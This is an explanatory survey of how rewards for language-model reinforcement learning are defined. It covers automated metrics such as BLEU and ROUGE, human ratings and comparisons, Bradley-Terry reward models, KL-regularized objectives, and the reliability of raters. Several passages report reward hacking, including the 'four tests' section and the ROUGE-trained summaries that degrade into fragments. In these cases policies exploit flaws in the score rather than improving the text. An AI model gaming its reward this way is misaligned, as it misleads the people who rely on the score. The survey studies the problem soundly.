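# Defining rewards for language models: human judgment, automated metrics, AI feedback and unsupervised signals

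## What a reward for text is and where it can come from

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of existing writing, and then usually to imitate a smaller set of good answers. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, something scores that answer with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers have taken rewards from word-overlap formulas, human raters, other language models and the model's own outputs, and the choice of source shapes what the trained model becomes good at.

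Getting the number is the hard part. In classical reinforcement learning, the task often supplies it. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. Text seldom comes with such a rule. Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. A reader may prefer one, but there is no fact to check that preference against, unlike an answer to the question of who is president. Summaries, explanations and advice are mostly more like the poems. Nobody has a formula for clarity or helpfulness, yet the algorithm needs a number for every text the model writes.

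More imitation would avoid the problem up to a point. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that example answers are expensive to write, and that there is no single correct response for qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and much of the field relies on this difference.

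### What training does with the reward

Researchers call the model under training the policy and write it π(y|x), the probability of producing text y in reply to prompt x. Each text it produces during training is a rollout. The reward r(x, y) is usually one number for the whole rollout, so a 300-word summary might receive 0.8 with no indication of which sentences contributed to it. The basic setup for language models has one prompt, one text and one score, whereas textbook reinforcement learning deals with long chains of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next.

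Simply raising the average reward causes trouble, because the reward is rarely a perfect measure. As Liu and colleagues explain, the policy can drift far from the model it started as and end up exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of writing better. The usual objective therefore charges a price for drifting:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over prompts and rollouts, and π₀ is the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's own rollouts. It is zero when the two models are identical and becomes large when the policy puts a lot of probability on texts that the starting model would almost never write. Trainers estimate it by computing each rollout's log-probability under both models and subtracting.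 A larger constant β penalizes this divergence more, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model but limits how far it can move to increase reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each text's new probability is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of the multiplied probabilities over all possible texts, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

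The derivation starts by writing out the KL term, which turns the objective into the average of r − β · log(π/π₀). Dividing by −β means we now minimize the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), this equals the average of log π − log(π₀ · exp(r/β)). Dividing the product π₀ · exp(r/β) by Z(x) makes it a proper probability distribution and adds a term, −log Z(x), that the policy cannot affect. The rest is the KL divergence between the policy and the rescaled product. It is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the optimal policy is the rescaled product.

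Suppose the starting model solves a math problem 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5, each correct answer's probability grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, before rescaling, and the optimal policy is right about 65% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the optimal policy is right more than 99.9% of the time. A text with zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Only differences between rewards for the same prompt affect the optimal policy, because Z(x) cancels any constant added to all of them.

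Z(x) sums over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a real language model, and training instead approaches the optimum in many small steps. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this, the policy generates several rollouts for the same prompt. The algorithm scores each rollout by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes rollouts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If every rollout in the group gets the same reward, the comparison provides no training signal.

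Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, dropped the KL penalty because their rewards were less prone to exploitation and longer training runs benefited from room to explore. With β at zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, and nothing in the objective limits the effect of errors in the reward.

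### How comparisons become a score

If people can compare texts but cannot reliably put a number on them, something has to convert comparisons into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assigns each item a hidden positive strength and assumes that one item beats another with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives the form used for language models:

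P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two summaries of the same article score 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1. Since sigmoid(1) is 0.73, the model gives a 73% chance that a rater picks the first. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, so the scores have no natural zero. This is harmless here because the optimal policy also depends only on differences.

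To apply this to texts that nobody has compared yet, developers train a reward model. They usually take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and show it pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a preference label recording which answer a rater chose. Training lowers this loss, averaged over the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

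For the two summaries above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring one and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. Training raises the chosen summary's score and lowers the other's, with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. The correction is therefore stronger after the unexpected label (0.73) than after the expected one (0.27). Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict the labels.

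The conversion loses some information. A 73% preference produces the same score difference whether every rater found the choice fairly close or 73% of raters firmly wanted one text and 27% firmly wanted the other. A single score per text also cannot represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair.

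Solving the optimal-policy formula for the reward gives r = β · log(π*/π₀) + β · log Z(x). The Z terms cancel in a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put the policy's own log-probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. This method, called direct preference optimization (DPO), still needs the same labels, whether they come from people or another source.

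### The sources of reward

Automated metrics came first. These formulas usually score a text by comparing it with a reference text that is taken as good. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on human judgments. People rate texts or, more often, choose the better of two, and a reward model trained on these judgments scores the policy's outputs during training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model supplies the preference labels or the scores. A language model prompted to do this is called an LLM judge.

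Some tasks allow a direct check of the output. If a prompt asks for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, a short program can extract the final answer and give a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. If a prompt asks for code, the program can run tests on that code. Researchers call these verifiable rewards.

Rubrics are meant to bring some of that precision to open-ended writing. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria for a text, which an LLM judge usually grades. In an example that Lambert reproduces, the prompt is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric first requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and then lists more subjective criteria such as clarity and engaging language.

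Unsupervised rewards come from the policy itself, for instance from its confidence in an answer or how many of its samples agree. They need no human labels or reference answers.

Wu's survey of the field, *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), distinguishes mainly between human feedback and automated feedback. Human feedback is high in quality but slow and costly to gather. Automated feedback scales, but may be less interpretable, less general and less aligned with what people want. The two categories overlap, though, because people wrote the reference translations, most of the answer keys and some of the rubrics used in automated feedback. Replacing human raters therefore often means moving human judgment to an earlier stage, where less of it covers more cases.

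### Four tests for a source

Each of these sources can be judged by whether its score tracks what people want from the text, whether the score is consistent, how much it costs to obtain, and whether it remains accurate when a model is trained to raise it.

Tracking is the most obvious requirement and often the hardest to establish. The usual check is whether the score agrees with careful human judgment. This works tolerably for a metric or an LLM judge, but it is awkward when the score itself comes from human judgment. One then has to check whether a paid rater's quick choice matches what the rater would think after more time, or what the eventual users want.

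Consistency is easier to measure. Inter-rater agreement is how far different raters agree with one another, and intra-rater agreement is how far one rater gives the same verdict on the same item twice. Raw percentages can mislead here, because raters who guess will still agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

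alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so that 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Say two raters each judge 100 texts as acceptable or not and disagree on 20. If both verdicts are equally common overall, chance alone would produce disagreement on about half the texts, and alpha is about 0.6. If 90% of all the verdicts are "acceptable", chance would produce disagreement on only about 18, and alpha falls to roughly −0.1, slightly worse than guessing, although the raters still agree on 80 texts out of 100. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of 0.8 or more and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

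A consistent source can still be wrong. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while preference data from language models has little noise but more bias. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but bias remains, and training builds it into the policy.

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. This gap of a hundredfold or more explains much of the interest in replacing human labelers with models, even where the models' labels are somewhat worse.

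The last test concerns reward hacking, raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. A policy that hacks its reward can keep scoring well on new prompts, because the flaw is in the measure itself. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that a reward model overrates. The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

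The formula for the optimal policy shows why training amplifies small errors in the reward. Suppose two answers are equally good and initially equally probable, but the reward overrates one by 2 points. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy produces the overrated answer about 55 (e⁴) times as often as the other. The error may have been so rare in the starting model's texts that no test of agreement with human raters would have detected it. During training, the reward keeps rising, while quality by an independent measure typically rises for a while and then falls. Detecting the fall requires a second measure not used in training, such as new human judgments.

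## 2015 to 2019: training on BLEU, ROUGE and other automated metrics

Automated metrics became the first rewards for text largely because researchers already had them. By 2015, people in machine translation, summarization and image captioning compared their systems by BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores. Most of these systems were recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time. Training raised the probability they gave to the next word of a human-written text, rather than optimizing the scores directly.

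*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) described two problems with training a model to predict the next word of human text. The first, which it called exposure bias, is that the model always predicts the next word after correct human text during training. When it later writes on its own, it has to continue from its own words, including wrong ones, which it was not trained to do, so errors build up. Feeding the model some of its own words during training could help, but it can also teach the model nonsense if the human text is still the target. For example, if the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again, because that is the fifth word of the human sentence.

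The other problem is that the training loss scores one word at a time, while BLEU and ROUGE score the whole text. These metrics count matching words, so they do not change smoothly as the model's weights change, and ordinary gradient training cannot use them. Reinforcement learning can, because it only needs a score for each finished text.

### How the metrics score a text

BLEU measures how many of a candidate's n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) also occur in the reference:

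BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that appear in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so writing "the" six times does not help. The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate in words. Without it, a candidate of two or three words likely to be in the reference could get a perfect p₁.

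If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the candidate is "the cat sat on a mat", five of the candidate's six words match, as do three of its five word pairs, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. The product 5/6 · 3/5 · 2/4 · 1/3 is 1/12, and its fourth root is about 0.54. The sentences are the same length, so the brevity penalty (BP) is 1 and BLEU is about 0.54.

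The candidate "the cat sat on no mat" also gets 0.54, because "no" breaks the same word sequences as "a". "The mat had a cat sitting on it" means nearly the same as the reference but gets 0, because it shares no three-word sequence with it and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Such errors matter less when the counts are pooled over a test set of thousands of sentences, but a reward has to grade each sentence separately.

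ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, emphasizes how much of the reference appears in the candidate. ROUGE-2 counts matching word pairs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. CIDEr compares an image caption with several human captions and gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the dataset.

### Higher scores

The first obstacle was the number of possible sentences. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words, a policy that starts from random weights almost never writes anything that earns a reward, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain reinforcement learning to converge in a reasonable time. Their solution, MIXER, first trains the model to predict the next word. It then applies reinforcement learning to only the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extends it back to the beginning.

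MIXER raised ROUGE-2 on news headlines from 13.0 to 16.2, BLEU on German-English translation from 17.7 to 20.7, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.2. But the gains depended on the training metric. The headline model trained on ROUGE had a BLEU score of 5.8, below the 8.2 of the model trained without reinforcement learning. Training on BLEU raised the score to 9.3.

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) simplified the method. MIXER needs an extra component that learns to predict the reward, so that training can tell whether a sentence did better or worse than expected. Self-critical training instead compares two captions that the model writes for each image. The model samples one from its probabilities and builds the other greedily, taking the most probable word at every step, as it would in actual use. The update depends on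 the difference between their rewards. For example, if the sampled caption gets a CIDEr score of 1.2 and the greedy one 0.9, training makes the sampled caption more probable. It becomes less probable if it scores below the greedy one.

On the test server of MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, this raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7. Rennie and colleagues also trained a smaller captioning model on each of four metrics in turn and scored the results on all four. The first row below gives the scores after next-word training alone, and the other rows give the change from there. (METEOR is another word-matching metric, which also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word.)

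| Reward used in training | CIDEr | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (next-word training) | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric rose most for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr also raised the other three, which is some evidence that those captions were better. Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered the other three. All four metrics are meant to measure caption quality, and before training they would have looked like reasonable substitutes for one another.

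Self-critical sequence training remained in use after 2019. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, described it as a popular way to train text generators and found that replacing the greedy output with a different baseline improved results without extra computation. A captioning system in *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still used CIDEr as its reward, with the average reward of several sampled captions as the baseline. GRPO uses a similar baseline, comparing each output's reward with the average for its group.

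### What human raters saw

A higher score on the training metric is weak evidence of better writing, so the more useful experiments used human ratings. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported one of the first large tests. Google's researchers considered BLEU unsuitable for single sentences and used a variant, GLEU, as the reward. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words, computes the share of the candidate's n-grams found in the reference and the share of the reference's found in the candidate, and takes the lower of the two. For "the cat sat on a mat", both shares are 11 out of 18, or 0.61. The paraphrase about the mat gets 0.19 instead of 0, but "the cat sat on no mat" still gets 0.61.

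In English-French translation, training on this reward after next-word training raised the average BLEU score of a single model from 38.95 to 39.92. In English-German, BLEU fell slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60. When eight English-French models were combined, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. People fluent in both languages then rated the combined models' translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6. The average rating was 4.46 without reinforcement learning and 4.44 with it, compared with 4.82 for human translations.

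The researchers suggested that 500 sentences may have been too few, that a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or that BLEU may differ from what readers value. The ratings also had problems. For example, one rater gave full marks to a French sentence with grammatical mistakes and a changed meaning. So the experiment does not show that the reward did harm. But the researchers considered the evidence of benefit too weak to include reinforcement learning in their experiments on Google's much larger production data.

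Training on ROUGE clearly harmed summaries. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained three versions of a model on 287,113 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The first learned only by next-word prediction, the second continued training with ROUGE-L as its reward, and the third used a weighted sum of both losses. Five people rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

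| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote the worst summaries. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button begins normally and then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." This summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the next-word model's summary of the same article scored 42. Such fragments can add a few matching words, and ROUGE-L does not require them to form a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

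Combining the losses fixed most of this. The next-word loss keeps the model close to the way people write, much as the KL penalty does in later systems. Raters preferred the combination even to next-word training alone, though it scored about two points lower on ROUGE-L than training only on ROUGE.

Another way to limit the harm from optimizing a metric was to use the reward to train only part of the system. Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, used reinforcement learning only to choose sentences from the article. A separate network, trained with ordinary supervised learning, rewrote them. Although the policy could still choose poor sentences, it could not garble their wording. In a comparison on 100 articles, human raters found the summaries more relevant and readable than those of a strong earlier system.

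### Whether the reward was doing the work

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) suspected that some of the gains in translation had little to do with the reward.

Choshen and colleagues argued that by the time reinforcement learning begins, a translation model puts most of its probability on a few candidates for the next word. Training can reward only words that the model samples, so a correct word far down the list may never be sampled. They simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from a real model's probabilities. The correct token received a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most probable at the start received 1, and all others received 0. Within 100,000 steps, the correct token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. In the real model, when the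 most probable token was wrong, the correct one ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

They then trained a German-English system with a BLEU-based reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. In a control run, they gave every output a reward of 1, and BLEU rose to 30.72.

A constant reward carries no information about quality, so something else must have raised the score. Choshen and colleagues think it rose because the model became more certain of the words it already rated most probable. If all rewards are positive, each update pushes up the probability of the sampled words, which are mostly words that were already probable. These pushes cancel out on average over all possible samples, but any single step is far more likely to raise the probability of the top words than to lower it. In the system trained on BLEU, the average entropy of the next-word distribution, a measure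 of the model's uncertainty, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant to make the average reward zero, which should make learning easier, the system stopped improving.

Few other papers from the period include a control like this one, but it covers only one language pair and a gain of 0.4 points. Greater certainty also cannot explain all the earlier results, because it would hardly make the choice of metric matter. In the captioning experiments, training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score by 15 points, while training on METEOR lowered it by 10. It is safer to conclude that training on a metric could change a model a lot when good alternatives were already among its likely outputs, and did little for a translation model when better translations were not.

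Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) were more optimistic about translation. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, they agreed that the training was unstable, but they set a new record on a standard Chinese-English test after comparing baselines and ways of distributing the reward, and adding monolingual text. It is hard to say how much of such a gain would remain in a comparison with a constant reward.

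### A reward learned from human ratings

ROUGE had a good reputation before anyone trained on it, and this was partly deserved, because ROUGE scores averaged over many articles rank summarization systems in roughly the order that people do. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a metric used for training has a harder task, telling a good summary from a mediocre one of the same article.

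Böhm and colleagues tested how well automated metrics agreed with human ratings of 2,500 summaries. The summaries covered 500 news articles, each with one summary written by a person and four by different systems, including two systems by Paulus and colleagues. Five people had rated each summary. The rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order and 0 means none, was 0.27 for ROUGE-L, 0.29 for ROUGE-1 and 0.31 for BLEU. Böhm and colleagues also counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and among the best two for its article. Of the summaries that ROUGE-L picked out as good, 39% were good by the human ratings.

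They then trained a reward model on the same ratings. It takes the article and the summary, without a reference summary, and converts them into numbers using BERT, a language model Google had trained on a large body of text. A small network turns these numbers into a score. One version learned to predict the ratings directly. The other learned from pairs of summaries of the same article, using the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability of a preference, and did slightly better. On summaries it had not seen in training, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, and 56% of the summaries it identified as good were good. Much of the improvement came from BERT. With simpler ways of encoding the text, the same network reached a correlation of only 0.32 to 0.35.

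A correlation of 0.51 is modest, and a policy might have exploited the remaining errors. So Böhm and colleagues trained summarizers on the new reward and asked people to rate the output. When they replaced the ROUGE reward in Chen and Bansal's system with the learned one, ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but the average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 on a scale from 1 to 3. Raters scored the new version higher on 75% of the articles and the ROUGE-trained version higher on 15%. Six of the ROUGE-trained version's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the new version's.

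A second system, which copies whole sentences from the article, averaged 2.52 with the learned reward. Two earlier systems trained on ROUGE averaged 2.27 and 1.66 in the same test. This comparison isolates the effect of the learned reward less well, because the systems differed in more than their rewards and the new one also received a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences.

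These tests were small, with 20 articles and three raters in the first and 30 articles and five raters in the second. In the first, Böhm and colleagues also added a length limit. Some errors remained. The rewriting network, which the learned reward did not train, attributed one boxer's promise to be on time to his opponent. Even so, by human judgment, a reward based on 2,500 rated summaries produced better summaries than one that compared each summary with a reference from a collection of 287,000. Translation researchers also began to train metrics on human ratings, and later compared these metrics with LLM judges.

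### Rewards without a reference text

Reference texts cost money to produce, and a good text may be very different from its reference. Two lines of work tried to score a text against its source instead.

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that a good summary should let a reader answer questions about the article. A program blanks out a name, such as a person or a place, in each of several sentences from the article. A question-answering model then tries to fill in the blanks using only the summary. One score measures how far its answers overlap with the missing names, and another is the probability it gives to the right answer. Neither score requires human-written questions or reference summaries.

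On the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected, the probability score had a rank correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L. The question-answering model had learned from normal prose and probably does worse on fragments, which could explain why the score correlates with readability.

Scialom and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of ROUGE-L and the two question-answering scores, with weights they had fitted to human ratings. Three people then rated summaries of 50 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

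| Training | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Weighted sum | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Weighted sum, plus test articles without references | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human-written summaries | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Readability collapsed even further under ROUGE-L than Paulus and colleagues had found, although this training also included a next-word loss. Mixing the losses therefore does not guarantee readable text. The weighted sum avoided the collapse and improved relevance. Weighting its three parts equally gave ROUGE-L more influence relative to the probability score and reduced readability to 5.94.

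Because the question-answering scores need no reference, Scialom and colleagues could also train on articles that nobody had summarized. This helped most when they trained on the same articles they would test the system on. That is legitimate if the aim is to summarize a known set of documents, but it is weaker evidence of how well the system would summarize new ones. Training on posts from the discussion site Reddit, which are quite unlike news, hardly improved relevance. The questions also cover only names, so a summary could misstate what people did and still score well, as long as the question-answering model could find the right names in it.

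In translation, the source itself can serve as the answer key. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, trained two models together, one from English to French and one from French to English. The first translates an English sentence s into French, giving a sentence m, and the second tries to recover the original. The reward for m is

r = α · log P_LM(m) + (1 − α) · log P(s | m)

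The first term comes from a language model trained on French text and measures how natural m is as French. The second is the log-probability that the French-English model assigns to the original sentence given only m. If m loses half of the meaning, the original becomes hard to recover and the reward drops. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.005, so nearly all the weight was on the second term. The process also runs in the other direction, starting from French sentences.

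Both models first need some ability to translate, which they learned from pairs of translated sentences. With all 12 million pairs, dual learning raised BLEU from 29.9 to 32.1 for English to French and from 27.5 to 29.8 for French to English. With only a tenth of the pairs, it raised French to English from 22.3 to 27.5, matching ordinary training on all of them. BLEU is better evidence here than in systems trained to raise it, because it was not part of the reward, though Xia and colleagues did not report human ratings. Two years later, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) described a system that used dual learning as one component.

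However, a wrong translation can receive a high reward. Suppose the first model always translates "Monday" as *mardi*, which means Tuesday, and the second always translates *mardi* as "Monday". The second model then recovers the original sentence, and the French is fluent, so the reward is high. *Dual Learning* (2020), a theoretical study of the method, allows for wrong translations that reconstruction does not detect. Training both models on real sentence pairs first makes such errors less likely, since they begin with mostly correct meanings, but the reward alone does not penalize a mistake they share.

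## 2017 to 2022: rewards from human ratings and comparisons

Böhm and colleagues built their reward from existing ratings. Anyone who collects judgments for training has to decide whether to ask people to score each text or to choose the better of two. Scores can show that both texts are bad, which a choice between them cannot. But scores only help if people mean roughly the same thing by the same score.

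### Five stars from eBay customers

The first attempt to train a translation model on feedback from real users relied on scores, and it failed. eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish, and customers who hovered over a title could see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 of these ratings, which covered 69,412 titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

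The customers' star ratings were almost unrelated to translation quality. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the customers' was −0.05. A listing for bush beans in three colors averaged 1.0 from customers and 4.66 from the annotators. Customers may have been rating the photograph, the product or their experience with the seller. The annotators also hardly agreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does, was 0.12). Most of the titles are strings of keywords, so it is often unclear what would make a translation good.

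Training directly on the star ratings changed the BLEU score from 28.38 to 28.19, and training on random ratings also gave 28.19. Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on the star ratings and used it to score new translations. The predicted rating rose, but BLEU stayed at about 28.4 because the reward model overrated translations with serious mistakes.

The model improved most when training ignored the star ratings. Training on all the translations in eBay's logs gave a BLEU score of 34.47, compared with 34.35 for only the five-star translations and 34.16 for a random selection of the same size. The model was learning what product titles look like, regardless of how customers rated the translations.

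Customers' clicks were more useful. If someone searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the words in the title that matched the search. Compared with learning from the logged translations alone, this raised a measure of how well titles matched searches from 63.2 to 68.1, although BLEU hardly changed. The reward still needed supervision from the logged translations, because on its own it would have taught the model to write only the search words.

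### Scores and comparisons side by side

The eBay result could mean that scores are a poor way to collect judgments, or just that shoppers don't judge translations well. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested scores and comparisons on the same material with people who had agreed to do the task carefully.

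The researchers took 400 German sentences from TED talks and translated each into English with two models, one trained on general text and one adapted to TED talks. They chose sentences whose two translations were similar in length but differed in quality, as measured by overlap with a reference translation. Sixteen university students fluent in both languages scored the 800 translations from 1 to 5. Fourteen students saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or stated no preference. Neither group saw the reference translations. To measure how consistent each person was, the researchers showed 200 of the single translations, or 100 of the pairs, a second time.

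| Krippendorff's alpha | Scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, scores standardized | 0.28 | – |
| Between raters, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Between raters, without inconsistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Same rater, repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Before any corrections, scores and pairwise comparisons were about equally unreliable, both far below the usual minimum of 0.667. Raters agreed with themselves more than with each other, and the students who compared pairs were more self-consistent than those who gave scores. With so few raters, though, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

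Raters disagreed on scores partly because they used the scale differently. One rater may give mostly 4s and 5s and another mostly 2s and 3s, even if both would rank the translations in the same order. Standardizing each rater's scores, by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation, removes this difference. This raised alpha from 0.23 to 0.28. No similar correction exists for comparisons.

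Kreutzer and colleagues then dropped the raters who contradicted themselves most. Eight of the 16 scorers remained and had an alpha of 0.51, while five of the 14 raters who compared pairs remained and had an alpha of 0.39. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence later used these two figures to argue that the common belief that comparisons are more reliable is false for translation. The data don't support so strong a claim, because the two groups had different cutoffs for consistency, few raters were left, and pairs came out slightly ahead when the researchers removed disputed translations instead of raters. The study does show that comparisons are not automatically more reliable.

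The students found comparing a little easier than scoring, rating them 5.7 and 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Scorers had trouble weighing different kinds of error, especially in long sentences with one or two serious mistakes. Those who compared pairs had trouble when the translations were nearly the same or equally bad.

Scores and comparisons differed more in how well a reward model could learn from them. One model learned to predict the average standardized score, and another used the Bradley-Terry model to learn from the share of raters who preferred each translation. Because 800 translations are very few, both also trained on 90,000 other translations scored with BLEU. The researchers then tested whether the models gave higher rewards to new translations that needed less editing to match a reference. The rank correlation was 0.22 for the model trained on scores and 0.13 for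 the one trained on pairs.

This gap may exist because 800 separate scores contain more information than 400 choices. Human inconsistency does not explain it, since the gap was just as wide when the researchers replaced the students' judgments with ones computed from BLEU (0.26 and 0.13).

Reinforcement learning raised the translation system's BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on scores, and to 27.8 with the one trained on pairs. Using the students' 800 scores directly, without a reward model to extend them to new translations, raised it only to 27.5. Dropping the inconsistent raters did not improve on 28.1 despite the much higher alpha, perhaps because averaging over all 16 people had already removed much of the noise.

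A gain of more than one point is large for 800 rated translations, although training on reference translations of TED talks could have added up to seven. Kreutzer and colleagues measured the gain only with automated metrics, and they had trained the reward model partly on BLEU scores. Their main results do not include a run with the BLEU-scored translations alone, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the students' ratings.

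### Why comparisons won anyway

Later work on language models nevertheless settled on comparisons. Lambert describes training on them as common practice, with scores sometimes kept as additional information. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, for example on an eight-point scale, but train the reward model only on which answer the rater preferred.

Comparisons are usually justified as more reliable than ratings. *SLiC-HF* (2023), which describes a way to train summarizers on human feedback, gives this as the reason for comparing summaries instead of rating them one at a time. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, argues that a model fitted to absolute scores suffers when experts score similar texts differently, and that relative preferences may generalize better. Kreutzer and colleagues complained in 2020 about "blanket statements" of this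 kind, and the translation study gives their complaint some support. Standardizing the scores already deals with part of the problem the textbook describes.

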